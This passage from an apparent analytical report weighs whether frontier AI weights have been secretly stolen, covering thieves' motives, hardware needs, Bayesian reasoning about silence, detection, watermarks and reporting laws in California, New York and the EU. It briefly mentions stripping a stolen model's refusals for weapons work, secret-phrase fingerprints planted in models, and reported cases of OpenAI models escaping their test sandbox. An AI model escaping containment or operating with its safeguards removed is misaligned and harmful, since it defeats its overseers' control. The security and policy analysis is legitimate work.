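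A thief might instead sell the weights to another government. Banerjee suggests a price of $100 million or more, but doubts the weights would be worth that much if anyone can download a model that is only a few months behind.

He sees more value in stealing an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research. If a lab's internal model made its researchers five times as productive, a rival that stole it could get a similar boost. The other strong motive is misuse, since a government or terrorist group could train away the model's refusals and use it for surveillance or weapons development.

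How quickly stolen weights lose their value depends on what the thief wants them for. A rival that wants to catch up has to keep stealing, because the lab will soon have a better model. Nevo was more worried about misuse, where the loss of value is much less important because a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after the lab releases its successor.

The thief also needs enough chips to hold the model in memory. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so two servers could run one copy of a two-terabyte model with a trillion weights. Rounding each weight to half a byte would shrink the model to about 500 gigabytes, small enough for one server, with some loss of quality. The leaked Miqu file was compressed in a similar way. A criminal group could rent that much hardware, although serving millions of customers or retraining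 the model heavily would take far more.

To use stolen weights, a thief also needs the keys if the lab encrypted them, and software that performs the right calculations in the right order. A frontier lab may not have published the design needed to write that software. In the forum discussion *How useful could stolen AI model weights be without knowing the architecture*, one person noted that a weight file usually lists each block of numbers with its size and often a helpful name, which reveals a good deal about the design. Another estimated that rebuilding the rest could take anywhere from many person-months to millions of person-years, depending on how unusual the design was. But both obstacles may matter little, because someone who can reach the weights can probably also copy the code that runs them.

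### How much silence should change our minds

A secret theft becomes public only if someone detects it and then discloses it. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore strong evidence against theft only if both steps are likely. Suppose *p* is the probability we would give to a theft before considering the silence, and *q* is the probability that a theft would have become public by now. Bayes' rule gives:

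probability of a theft, given silence = *p*(1 − *q*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)]

If the starting probability of a theft is 30 per cent, and a theft would have become public 20 per cent of the time, the probability of an unreported theft is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The total probability of no public report is 0.24 + 0.7 = 0.94. The lack of a report therefore lowers the probability of a theft only to 0.24 ÷ 0.94, or about 26 per cent. If a theft would have become public 80 per cent of the time, the probability falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.76, or about 8 per cent.

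| Starting probability of a theft | If 20% of thefts become public | If 50% do | If 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 26% | 18% | 8% |
| 60% | 55% | 43% | 23% |

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured either. But the table shows that two people who disagree about the starting probability will still disagree after years without a reported theft, unless they think thefts nearly always become public.

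An 80 per cent chance of publicity also requires high rates at two stages, such as labs detecting about 90 per cent of thefts and the public hearing of about 90 per cent of those.

The lack of public reports is stronger evidence against many thefts than against one. If three separate thefts each had a 20 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that at least one would have done so is about 49 per cent. The lack of reports is also weaker evidence about recent months. The public learned of OpenAI's 2023 breach more than a year after it happened, so a theft in the autumn of 2026 could easily still be secret.

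### Would a lab notice?

Ladish argued in 2024 that victims never detect most state operations. He cited leaked lists of NSA targets, which are suggestive. They can't be used to calculate a detection rate for AI labs, because some targets may have noticed the intrusion and kept quiet, and many probably had weaker security than a lab has today.

Nevo's example was the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019. Hackers believed to work for Russia's foreign intelligence service added a backdoor to software updates that 18,000 organisations installed. They then targeted more than 200 of these organisations more closely, including Microsoft and several US government departments. The hackers went undetected for about 14 months, until the security company FireEye discovered the campaign while investigating a breach of its own systems. If hundreds of well-defended organisations could miss the same intruders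 for a year, an AI lab could too.

Nevo added that investigators know which networks the hackers entered but not everything they took. Governments often classify such details, and companies often play them down.

Theft of weights is easier to detect than theft of emails, however. Toner told senators that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes, which makes stealing it "non-trivial but possible". A lab that limits and monitors outgoing data has a decent chance of noticing a transfer that large, unless the thief moves the data slowly or has disabled the monitoring. The files Ding took from Google were far smaller.

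The lab might also recognise its model later if the thief offered it to the public. Banerjee suggests training a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase, which the developer can then type into a suspected copy. Mensch said the leaked Mistral model carried a watermark. The *International AI Safety Report* describes research on marking weights and tracing which model another came from, but making the marks survive later changes to the model is still an unsolved problem. These methods don't help if the thief runs the model only in private.

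A government could discover a theft through its own spying before the lab did. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers lack governments' access to classified intelligence about threats. An agency that learned of a theft this way might warn the lab but would have good reason not to tell the public how it knew.

### Would a lab have to tell anyone?

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these include unauthorized copying of a frontier model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". Under that rule, a lab that discovered a foreign spy had copied its best model would not have to report it unless the theft caused death or injury.

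The narrow wording was deliberate. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, one amendment to the bill limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm".

Even a reportable theft would not automatically become public. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of the reports, anonymised and combined. The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. That might make it risky for a lab to deny a theft outright, but the lab could still say nothing.

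New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the governor first signed required developers to report a theft of weights if the theft provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, according to the National Law Review. That could have covered a theft before anyone was hurt. Lawmakers then amended the act to include the same death-or-injury condition as California's law, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers must report within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

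The European Union's rules cover more thefts. Its AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and *Recital 115* of the act mentions model theft among the threats they should defend against. The 2025 *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) gives the details. The code is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. According to CSET, regulators presume that a company following the code meets its duties under the act.

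Signatories promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of weights from secure storage, to the EU's AI Office within five days of becoming aware of it. This applies even if nobody was hurt, and a breach includes an outsider gaining access to the weights without copying them. The company must then update its report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of doing so.

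A lab reluctant to report a theft might still argue that it doesn't have to, because the code says that the AI Act's definitions prevail, and the act defines a serious incident by harms such as death, damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. The rules are also new. The European Commission was due to start enforcing them on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

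| Rules | Must a lab report a theft that has hurt nobody? | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | No | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York, from January 2027 | No | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Yes, if the lab has signed | AI Office | 5 days |

The United States has no federal equivalent. Toner told the Senate in April 2026 that there was no federal regulatory framework for AI, and she recommended requiring companies to disclose more about their models. The nearest thing to a duty to tell the public is a general securities rule, which does not apply to privately owned labs. It requires a company with listed shares to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material to investors. The company makes that judgment itself, and the attorney general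 can delay disclosure on national security grounds.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts this with California's law on data breaches, which makes companies reveal that they have been hacked. That law protects personal information, so it would require a lab to notify customers if their data were stolen, but not if only its weights were. KQED also pointed out that other developers' silence did not show that their models had never escaped from tests. Silence about theft likewise does not show that no weights have been stolen.

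A lab would still struggle to keep a known theft secret for long. Dozens of people would have to work on the response, and two anonymous sources were enough to expose the 2023 breach. OpenAI and Anthropic also volunteered embarrassing details about several incidents in 2026. The public would probably hear eventually about most thefts that a lab detected, but a lab would probably detect fewer than half of the thefts by a top intelligence service. If labs detected 40 per cent of such thefts and the public heard about 70 per cent of those, 28 per cent would become public. The lack of any public report would then lower the probability that a theft had occurred from, say, 30 per cent to about 24 per cent.

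### Why distil a model you already have?

Anthropic says three Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers, so they probably didn't have its weights. A company with the weights would not have needed the accounts, because it could have produced the answers on its own machines, along with the hidden reasoning and full probabilities that customers don't see. This evidence doesn't depend on anyone detecting or disclosing a theft.

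This is a good argument about those companies and the models they were copying. It is weaker for older models, because a company with last year's weights would still want answers from this year's model, as MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests. A company short of chips might also prefer to buy answers generated on someone else's hardware.

The argument applies much less to governments. An intelligence service might use stolen weights for hacking or for analysing what it collects, and sharing them with companies would increase the number of people who could reveal the theft. Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to release a stolen model because exposing the theft would harm them diplomatically. A service could also give companies only training data produced by the stolen model. To outsiders, the result would look much like ordinary distillation.

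But keeping stolen weights secret also limits how much the thief can gain from them. China's government wants its AI companies to catch up, and weights that stay inside an intelligence agency do little to help them. The longer Chinese companies keep paying for fraudulent accounts, the less likely it is that the state has a current American model and is sharing the benefits widely. The state could still have one that it uses only for espionage.

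Under the scoring rules, the NovelAI theft makes prediction 7 partly borne out because it is a confirmed theft of lesser weights. This reading is generous because the people who gave the warnings were worried about frontier labs rather than companies that make anime generators. The prediction remains untestable for frontier weights because at least one leading lab admits that its protection doesn't cover states that target it, and a state could have copied the lab's weights without anyone outside that state knowing.
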